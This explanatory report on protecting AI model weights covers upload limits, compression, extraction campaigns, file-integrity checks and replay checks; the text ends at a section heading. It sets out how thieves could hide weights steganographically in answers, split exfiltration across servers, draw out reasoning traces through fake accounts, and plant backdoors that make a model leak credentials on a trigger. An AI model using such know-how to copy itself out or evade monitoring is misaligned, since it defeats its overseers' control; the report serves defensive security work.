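Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect the contents of outgoing traffic. They search for patterns, such as a 16-digit number that passes the arithmetic check for payment cards, or compare the hashes of outgoing files with those of protected ones. More elaborate tools keep fingerprints of many short fragments of protected files, so they can recognise a paragraph copied from a secret report into an email.

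All of these methods fail if the sender changes the encoding. In Base64, a standard way to write data as plain text, the word "secret" becomes "c2VjcmV0", and a search for the original word misses it. A good tool decodes Base64 before searching, but it can't try every possible transformation or reverse encryption without the key. Pattern, hash and fragment matching therefore all miss data inside a password-protected archive.

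Content matching is especially poor at detecting stolen model weights. A thief has to preserve the words of a stolen contract but can change every number in a set of weights slightly and still have a working model. Rounding the numbers, as engineers routinely do to save memory, changes all the fragments a DLP tool would look for.

It makes more sense to define what data may leave the network and block everything else. An inference server for a chatbot should send text in a known format, so a gateway can reject anything that doesn't fit. This wouldn't work on an office network, where people send all kinds of files. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes a stricter version, in which a language model checks whether outgoing text is as predictable as ordinary language. Encrypted or compressed data written out as text would fail that test.

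A thief then has to hide the weights inside plausible answers, which is much slower. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check on the answers that aims to increase the time covert theft takes from minutes and hours to days and years.

### Why the size of the weights helps

Model weights are unusually large for secrets. A password fits in a single message, and a copy of the company's source code might fit on a phone. A slow connection therefore protects weights in a way that it can't protect a password.

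The transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes 8,000 seconds at a gigabit per second. The table compares the terabyte with a 10 GB customer database.

| Outbound rate | Database, 10 GB | Model weights, 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 93 days |

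An intruder could steal the weights overnight at 1 Gbit/s, but would have to stay undiscovered for three months at 1 Mbit/s. Unlike an alarm, a rate limit slows the theft even if nobody notices it, as long as the defender keeps the limit in place.

The difficulty is that customers need their answers, and those go out over the same connection.

### Greenblatt's upload limit

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping the total data that inference servers can send, not just the rate. If the cap is smaller than the model's weights, an attacker can't send all of them out over the network, even with complete control of the servers. Greenblatt worked out what such a limit would require, though he didn't claim to have invented the idea.

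The proposal depends on how large a model's total lifetime output is compared with the model itself. Greenblatt expected the two to be within a few orders of magnitude for a company's best model, and possibly similar. He reasoned that a company spending far more on running a model than on training it would do better to spend some of that money on training a better one. So the number of tokens a model processes in use should not greatly exceed the number it was trained on, which under a common rule of thumb is about 20 times its number of parameters. Many of the tokens processed in use are prompts, which the data centre doesn't have to send out.

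He then suggested compressing the answers. The strong model runs in an inner data centre, and an outer data centre serves customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose loss the company could accept. The inner data centre uses the weaker model's predictions to compress each answer, so words that model would have predicted take almost no bits. It sends only the compressed answer over the limited link. The outer data centre decompresses it with its own copy of the weaker model and sends the full text to the customer.

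Greenblatt illustrated this with a future model whose weights fill 100 terabytes, used to write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. He called that level of compression optimistic. In a small experiment that accompanied the proposal, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token but thought a tenth of a bit was unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model itself, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

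To enforce the limit, Greenblatt would build a data centre with one entrance and split the signal in its fibre-optic cables between several independent monitors. The outgoing cables would be physically unable to carry data fast. He gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply guaranteeing protection against network theft, and gave limits about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He also noted that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

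### Objections to the limit

Greenblatt later became somewhat less confident, because companies had begun to favour smaller models that do more work per question. A smaller model is quicker to steal and sends out more text relative to its size. However, these models produce long chains of reasoning that can stay in the data centre, since customers don't usually need to see them.

A more serious problem is how much text popular models produce. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post that accompanies a paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI sends about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A limit on outbound data high enough to allow that traffic would therefore delay a thief by only about a day.

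Even this delay may be an overestimate. The calculation starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens a day. At two bytes per token, that is 2 TB, but the post gives roughly 500 GB. With that corrected, the remaining steps give about 4 TB a day for OpenAI, and the delay falls to six hours. One reader of the post estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and the same range for the size of the weights, and the author largely agreed. Those ranges give a delay of between 2.4 hours and 10 days.

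So the strongest version of Greenblatt's limit, which would be too low for the weights ever to be sent out, looks impractical for a popular public model unless compression improves a great deal. It may still suit a model that a company uses mainly for its own research.

The one-day figure also assumes the thief takes over the entire connection, and customers would soon complain if every answer stopped. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity. If customers need 1 TB a day and the limit is 1.2 TB, the thief has 0.2 TB a day, and stealing a 1 TB model takes five days. However, a limit high enough for the busiest hour leaves plenty of spare capacity at night.

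Compression has also improved since 2024. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that a general model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size, and a version with add-ons for particular subjects compressed them to 9 per cent. If the developer lowers the limit on outbound data to match, the one-day delay becomes five days with the general model and about ten with the add-ons.

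The paper also tests a more drastic method. A small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the protected servers. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier problems and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. According to the post, the method isn't ready for production. It would be hard to sell customers a strong model that delivers only part of its advantage.

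Greenblatt acknowledged that an intruder could run the model inside the hacked data centre without copying it out. A limit on outbound data hardly affects this use of stolen access. He thought such use would do less damage than a stolen copy and would be hard to keep up unnoticed.

Attackers can also compress the weights before sending them. Greenblatt expected compression to save them "some constant factor", but gave no number. If the factor were two, a defender could largely ignore compression.

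### What compression does to the transfer time

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that factor in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Earlier compression research aimed for models that run quickly while compressed. A thief doesn't need that, so they can compress the model much more heavily, then expand and partly retrain the stolen copy on their own machines.

They assume an attacker who already controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic for the expected format, so the attacker opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. Part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so the attacker has to keep going until the end. The time in days is

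```
T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)
```

where M is the size of the model in bits, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper describes c as a reduction in size, but the formula works only if c is the fraction that remains. Compression to a thirty-second of the original size means c = 1/32.

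Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB. They allow the attacker at most 200,000 accounts, 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and at most a tenth of each answer. With both at the maximum, the formula gives these times:

| What an average user receives each day | Full weights | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
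| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output affects the speed of theft even more than compression does. Adding one image a day to the text makes the theft about fifty times faster. The increase from text to video is so large that a developer has good reason to keep the weights on servers that send out only text, and to produce images and video on separate servers with no access to the main model. Brown and colleagues suggest this kind of separation.

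The first row also shows how much the format check slows a thief. A hundred million users who each receive ten pages of text a day receive 3 TB in total, nearly the size of the model. A thief who could fill the whole connection with weights would need a little over a day. The thief in the first row can use only one part in 5,000 of that capacity, and needs more than 16 years without compression. The numbers for accounts and hidden data are rough guesses, so the 16 years is only a rough estimate. Even so, most of the delay comes from forcing the thief to hide the weights, and comparatively little from the limit itself.

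The experiments support a smaller saving than 32-fold. The main test compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After expansion and some retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. The same retraining applied to random numbers gave a score of 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the recovered ability came from the compressed weights. However, the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, which the small loss on MMLU doesn't show.

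The same researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, which did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 when compressed about 7-fold, to 2.26 bits per parameter. The comparison isn't fair to the larger model because they had retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, but the result doesn't support the idea that bigger models survive compression better.

That idea rests on another measurement, in which the compressed parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals even at a tenth of a bit each, which would be 160-fold compression. Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations of that model, so their work does not show whether it could still answer questions after compression. Leading models are larger still and have not been tested.

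How much a thief gains from compressing a model also depends on the format of the copy on the server. Companies often run models in a format that is already two to four times smaller than the original. A thief who compresses a four-bit copy to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks it by a factor of about 3.5, not 14.

Even so, a defender should plan for something like the smaller result. With sixteen-fold compression, sending a terabyte of weights would take under six days instead of 93 at 1 Mbit/s, and about 14 hours instead of 9.3 days at 10 Mbit/s. A developer who set a limit based on the full size of the weights would have much less time than planned.

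Compression also takes computing work on the hacked server, which Brown and colleagues note the defender might detect. However, the load on inference servers varies a lot, and a patient thief could compress the model a piece at a time.

They also tested defences. Retraining a model to make it harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers could undo this for a single layer with little computing, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

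The most successful defence hides a 128-bit mark in the weights that records when and where (such as the data centre or server) each copy was made. This doesn't slow the theft, but if a stolen copy turned up, investigators could use the mark to work out which server's traffic records to examine. The mark takes a tenth of a second to compute. It survived further training of the model, although nobody tried to remove it on purpose.

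### Limits in use and in draft standards

Anthropic described its egress bandwidth controls as "preliminary" when it announced them in May 2025. Security systems can block outbound traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. The company expected to eventually set limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the model weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of its network.

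It also reported that detection and response improved more generally, because staff had to find out what was leaving and why before they could limit outbound traffic. A company might get that benefit even from a limit too loose to stop a theft.

Few later details are public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, gives no rate for the limit on outbound data and no target for lowering it. The company promises to keep protections for its most capable models at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, and it redacts some details to avoid helping attackers. It also plans to put inference systems in isolated environments soon. This is consistent with much tighter limits than in 2025, but outsiders can't check whether the limits have changed.

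The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, comes from a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, model weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a group of isolated machines in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. This limit is meant to hold even if every other control fails and nobody detects an attempt to steal the weights.

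The draft would let each company set the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It states the assumption behind the limit, that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and requires other controls where this is false. The assumption is more plausible for the draft's main use case, a company whose models mostly do AI research internally, than for a public chatbot. Companies can reduce the output by removing the model's reasoning from its answers and by summarising results inside the enclave.

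None of these limits protects small secrets. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, an attacker could send out a 100 MB fine-tuned add-on in 2.4 hours and a file of research notes in seconds.

### Large transfers that the company needs

Some legitimate transfers are as large as the theft that the limit should prevent. The imaginary developer saves a two-terabyte checkpoint twice a day. If it copies each one to a second site, it sends 4 TB a day, an average of about 370 Mbit/s. A limit high enough to allow this would also let a thief take a complete checkpoint every 12 hours. With a limit of 10 Mbit/s, copying a single checkpoint would take more than 18 days, and the training run would produce about 37 more in that time.

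A tight limit on outbound data is therefore realistic for inference servers but not for the storage that supports training. An intruder would look for any exception made for replication, so it is safer to give replication its own connection, which reaches only the second site, and to compare the bytes sent each day with the size of the checkpoints due. An extra copy would then show up as a mismatch, even though the normal volume is enormous.

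The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would not allow the exception. It forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Copying a finished model to a partner this way is inconvenient but feasible. Training one model across several sites may not be feasible, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, exchanging them once a day on physical media.

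Thieves can also divide a large transfer among many servers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 inference servers that each send about 10 kB a second, the rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured between their machines. A thief who doubles the traffic of one server needs more than three years to send out a terabyte, but only about 28 hours if all 1,000 servers do the same and each sends a different piece. A server whose traffic doubles for a day may not trigger an alert, since inference traffic is bursty.

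Adding up the servers' traffic makes the theft easier to see. If each server's traffic typically varies by as much as its own average, and the servers vary independently, the total for 1,000 servers varies by only about 3 per cent, so a doubling would be obvious. In practice the servers aren't independent, because customers everywhere are busier at certain hours or after a product launch. The total therefore varies by more than 3 per cent, but it is still a much better signal than 1,000 separate measurements.

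The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each server. If each server is capped at 1 Mbit/s, 100 servers can together send a terabyte in 22 hours. The total also has to cover all sites. If the developer's data centre, its rented cloud and its partner each allow 10 Mbit/s, a thief with access to all three can take a third of the weights from each and finish in about three days instead of nine.

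## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its query interface

Model extraction requires only the model's answers, which any limit on outbound data must let through to customers. The attacker opens an account, sends prompts through the API (the interface that lets programs query a model), and pays for the replies, without accessing the weights. The traffic is also small. If each answer is 4 KB, a million answers total 4 GB, a tiny part of what a popular chatbot sends in a day.

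According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google saw no direct attacks on leading AI models during 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. It did see frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, who did not need to break in because Google sells access to its models.

The operator's servers handle every request, so the operator normally has a record of each one. An extractor's requests are hard to tell from a customer's because each is a permitted query that someone has paid for or charged to a stolen key.

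### What the attacker is trying to copy

The most literal way to copy a model is to recover its exact parameters. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) did this for one layer. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the list is far shorter than the vocabulary, an attacker can use the scores from thousands of prompts to work out the list's length and, with enough queries, the table itself. For under $20, the researchers recovered the table for two small OpenAI models, apart from a mathematical transformation they couldn't determine. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's table would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to hinder the attack. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, since one layer can't answer questions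 on its own.

Most extractors instead train their own model to imitate the stronger one. They send the stronger model a large set of prompts and fine-tune their own model on the answers. They can also have the stronger model grade their own model's attempts, then train it to earn higher grades. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many answers the attacker can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

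Some attackers want the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer, because another model can learn from them how to work through a problem. Companies usually hide or summarise the traces, so attackers try to make the model write them out. The Forum describes three methods: asking for the reasoning directly, submitting a draft argument for the model to criticise, and asking the model to grade an answer and explain its criteria. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted Anthropic's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may not match what the model originally did, but it can still be used for training.

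### From single accounts to groups of accounts

Early detectors examined one customer's queries at a time. Juuti and colleagues published one of the first, PRADA, in 2019 and tested it on image classifiers. For each new image, PRADA measured the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model had put in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attackers at the time made many of their images by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve and triggered an alarm. In its designers' tests, PRADA caught every attack then known, with no false alarms. But an attacker who spread the queries over several accounts would leave a shorter, less revealing history in each.

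Chatbot customers' queries have no comparable normal curve, since one customer may send only invoices while another switches from recipes to tax law. Anthropic now uses classifiers (models that sort requests into categories) and behavioural fingerprints to recognise extraction, including attempts to draw out a model's reasoning. It uses separate tools to find accounts acting together. A classifier trained on known campaigns should catch repeats well, but it may miss a campaign that uses a new style of prompt.

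Query volume is the simplest signal. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for usage out of proportion to the subscription (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

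The spread of topics is harder to interpret. Anthropic treats heavy concentration on a few valuable abilities, such as coding, as a typical sign of extraction. Google inferred extraction from the opposite pattern, a campaign whose questions covered many kinds of tasks.

Repeated templates are stronger evidence of copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for an expert data analyst's insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Such a prompt is harmless on its own, but it is a sign of copying when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A defender can look for shared templates by replacing names, numbers and pasted documents with placeholders, then counting how many accounts send the same remaining text. An attacker can respond by having a model reword every prompt.

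Links between accounts take more effort to hide. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In another campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, a second Chinese AI company. Linking accounts is the part of the work that most resembles XDR, because it uses billing, sign-up and network records as well as the prompts. A shared network address is weak evidence by itself, though, since everyone on a university campus may have the same one.

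Attackers also divide their requests between a developer's API and its partners' clouds, so no single company sees the full volume. The three agencies recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed extraction attempts in February 2026. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in one attempt to obtain Gemini's reasoning traces. It said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces, but it didn't name the attacker. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about DeepSeek. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes passages in which OpenAI described Chinese companies using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions. OpenAI also said these companies had moved beyond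 extracting reasoning to longer processes that generate training data, clean it and rank the results.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted weeks to months. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

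Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

By September the numbers were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude and said it had shut their campaigns down. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with some that Infobae reported.

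| Company accused | Disclosed | Period of activity | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Weeks to months | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Weeks to months | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Weeks to months | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
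| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | June to July | Over 3.4 million |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which a busy programmer could also reach with a coding agent that sends a new request at every step. But each of Alibaba's requests contained the same instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer, which is a much better clue than the volume.

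Moonshot would have been harder to spot. According to Anthropic, it secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It sent about 300,000 questions in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A volume threshold low enough to catch that would flag almost every user. The questions also came from real customers, so their topics and wording would look natural.

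The extraction continued after Anthropic's public accusation. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported the accusation against Alibaba-linked operators in June, and Anthropic's later count includes exchanges in July.

All these attributions are the companies' own. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its February attributions, citing network addresses, request details, infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by industry partners, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also used the disclosure to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. In September the three US agencies named six companies, five of which Anthropic had also accused. This offers some corroboration, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' data, and some of their dates look wrong. They list GPT-5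 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the February accusations. China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation "pure slander". Computer Weekly points out that the American developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

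### An honest customer who resembles an extractor

Suppose an insurer wants to choose a model for processing claims. It takes 20,000 old claims, pairs each with five versions of the instructions, and sends the resulting 100,000 prompts to a developer's model in one night. It asks for full reasoning because its regulator will want to know why a claim failed. It then has the model grade a rival model's answers against a list of criteria. The account is a week old and had sent almost nothing before that night.

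Nearly every signal points to extraction. The insurer's prompts are about as numerous as those in the campaign Google found, follow five templates on one subject, and ask for reasoning. Anthropic also lists grading against set criteria among the things DeepSeek wanted from Claude. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method on its list has harmless uses, and calls detection a significant technical challenge for that reason.

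A few details favour the insurer. The requests come from one account in the company's name, and no other account is sending the same templates. A fair comparison between models also needs a fixed set of questions, so a second round of testing would repeat the same 20,000 claims. Someone collecting training data would usually prefer new questions. But the insurer could keep the answers and later train a model on them, using machines the developer can't monitor.

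The developer should therefore contact the insurer before doing anything else. Blocking the account might lose a customer, but secretly degrading the answers it receives could do more harm, because the insurer would get false test results and might choose the wrong model. The three agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected extractors, and Google says its real-time defences can reduce the performance of a model trained on the answers.

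### One attacker with thousands of accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can keep each one below any threshold that the insurer would cross. With 20,000 accounts sending ten prompts a day each, ten million exchanges take 50 days. Separate payment cards, varied wording and random timing would remove many of the remaining links between the accounts. Some extractors don't need accounts of their own. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

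The developer may also lack records of the prompts, because some customers use services with "zero data retention", where nobody stores them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that used such a service to hide what researchers in unsupported regions were asking Claude. That case involved biological misuse rather than extraction, but an extractor could do the same, leaving the developer with no text to search for repeated templates.

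Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic strengthened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because attackers most often exploited these routes. The checks also add paperwork and delay for honest students and small companies. Banning accounts alone works only briefly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the research platform, its operator regained access within days, and within weeks was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described companies' efforts against misuse in general as having "mixed success", and noted that companies must weigh prevention against easy access.

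Rate limits increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. With a cap of 100 exchanges per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak. The same cap could interrupt a programmer's coding agent early in the day and would extend the insurer's overnight test to 1,000 days. The cap would have no effect on an operation like Moonshot's, which used six questions per account.

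Shortening the reasoning that customers see protects the full traces even when the developer hasn't identified the attacker. Google normally summarises Gemini's reasoning for this purpose, and perhaps others, but this makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer, which the insurer's regulator wants to know. The protection is also imperfect. Google says it stopped the attempt it described, but Anthropic says Moonshot obtained Claude's traces by replaying material between sessions. Even without the traces, attackers can still train on the final answers.

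Altering the answers sent to suspected extractors has a similar weakness. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect this, and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one.

The best evidence that defences can deter an attacker is Zhipu's change of target. According to Infobae's summary, Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences harder to beat and turned to the older Opus 4.6. However, the three agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, so the same defences apparently did not stop every attacker.

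Anthropic's count for Moonshot rose from 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure to 23 million in the September one, despite the measures Anthropic announced in between. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the White House official Michael Kratsios, who argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities as detection improves, but the summer's figures don't yet support his argument.

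Counts of exchanges are a poor measure of the defences because they leave out campaigns that nobody noticed. Google's and Anthropic's February disclosures also give no false-positive rate. A developer could learn more by hiring a team to try to extract its model through ordinary accounts. It could then measure how many answers the team collected before being detected, how well a model trained on those answers imitated the original, and how many honest customers the same detection rules blocked.

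## Checking a model's files and answers for tampering and hidden data

Extraction leaves the developer's model unchanged, but an intruder who can write to storage or control an inference server can also alter the model that customers use or hide stolen weights in its answers. Access logs and traffic counts may show little sign of either. A defender can look for both by comparing the model file on the server with the one the company approved, and the answers customers received with those the approved model would have given.

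### What file checks prove

If a file on an inference server has the same hash, or fingerprint, as the version in the registry, the two are identical for all practical purposes. The match doesn't show who made the file, or whether it was safe when somebody registered it. An intruder who can write to both the server and the registry can replace the file and its recorded hash so that they still match.

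A digital signature makes it harder for an intruder to replace both a model file and its hash without being detected. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so the intruder would also need the private key. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved this exact file, but the file may still be unsafe, because a publisher can unknowingly sign a model that an intruder has already altered.

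Registry records supply a model file's history, which the hash can't do because every conversion changes it. When the imaginary developer halves a model's precision to save memory, the smaller file has an unrelated hash, and only a record of the conversion links it to the original. If engineers make such copies without registering them, the hash check will fail on every server that uses one, and somebody will eventually switch the check off.

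| Check | What a match proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone recorded the hash | Earlier changes; an intruder who can edit the record |
| Signature | A holder of the publisher's key approved this file | A stolen key; a file that was already bad |
| Registry record | Somebody approved this version, from a known source | Copies and conversions that nobody registered |
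| Hash at loading | The server started from the approved file | Later changes in memory; a server that reports a false match |

A file can change after it arrives, so the server should check it again every time it loads the file. Hashing two terabytes at 2 GB a second takes about 17 minutes, a long delay during an outage, but if the model is stored as 400 files, many processes can share the work. An intruder who controls the server can make it report a match without checking anything, so a separate machine should do the comparison.

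Loading a model file can be dangerous because many use Pickle, a format that can run code when someone opens the file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* relays a warning from F5 Labs, a security research group, that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files and that a repository's own scans don't guarantee safety. Ordinary endpoint monitoring is useful here because it can detect when a program that should only be reading numbers opens a command shell or contacts an unknown address.

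### Why behavioural tests can miss a backdoor

In October 2026, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Help Net Security, the two firms advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published before relying on tests of how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. The partner that hosts the imaginary developer's model is in much the same position as someone who downloads a model, so the advice is useful to that partner too.

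The order matters because of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, it disclosed the project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. They concluded that almost nothing a company runs today would detect such a backdoor.

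More testing doesn't help much. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger. Real testers don't choose at random, but the attacker can pick something no tester would think of. The trigger could also be a situation, such as a particular tool or date, that the test environment doesn't reproduce.

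A hash check catches changes to a model file that are too small or too well hidden for tests to find. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters, in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned. Any such change alters the file's hash, so comparing it with a hash recorded beforehand would reveal the tampering. If the attacker corrupted the training data instead, the developer would register and sign a model that already contained the backdoor, and every later file check would pass.

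The defender can then only hope to catch the backdoor in action. The decoy credentials described earlier work well for this. If the developer leaves one in a project folder that a coding model can read, any use of it raises an alarm, even if nobody knows the trigger.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Many downloaded models have no signature or trustworthy history. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which estimates from the models themselves whether two share a common origin. The kit first compares their designs. If that doesn't settle the question, it compares their weights in five ways. One compares the geometric relationships between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, because these relationships survive fine-tuning. Another compares weight values directly, because the weights of separately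 trained models show almost no correlation. The kit leaves shared vocabularies out of its score because unrelated models often use the same one.

Cisco tested it on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, and it classified 107 of the 111 correctly. The published error rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

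These results are good, but they concern only a model's ancestry. The kit recognised every fine-tuned or compressed copy in the benchmark as a relative of its original, but a backdoored copy would normally be a relative too, so a high score doesn't rule out tampering. The kit is better at exposing a false claim that someone trained a model from scratch. A developer could also use it to check whether a model on a public website descends from its stolen weights, but not if the thief only offers answers through an API, because the developer would have no weights to compare.

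### Replaying an answer

Even if every file check passes, an intruder who controls the software on an inference server could run a different model in place of the approved one. Or they could keep the approved model and interfere with its choice of words to hide pieces of the weights in its answers, as in the slow thefts described earlier. Hiding data this way is called steganography.

Both kinds of interference change how the server picks tokens, and a defender can check those picks. A model gives every possible next token a score. To vary the answers, the server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number from which a program can generate the same "random" sequence again. Here is a model with only three tokens to choose from, completing "The cat sat on the":

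| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| sofa | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| roof | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The server picks "sofa". Over many seeds, it would pick "mat" about 49 per cent of the time, "sofa" 40 per cent and "roof" 11 per cent, but with this seed it should always pick "sofa". In a replay check, a trusted machine recalculates the totals using the same weights, prompt and seed. If the customer received "roof", the machine finds a mismatch with a gap of 0.9, the difference between 2.4 and 1.5.

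The trusted machine reads the answer that the server sent and works out, at each position, which token the seed should have produced after the preceding text. If it wrote its own answer from the beginning, the two texts would diverge after one different token, and later comparisons would be meaningless. Reading the existing answer also takes less computing time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

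### Why honest machines disagree

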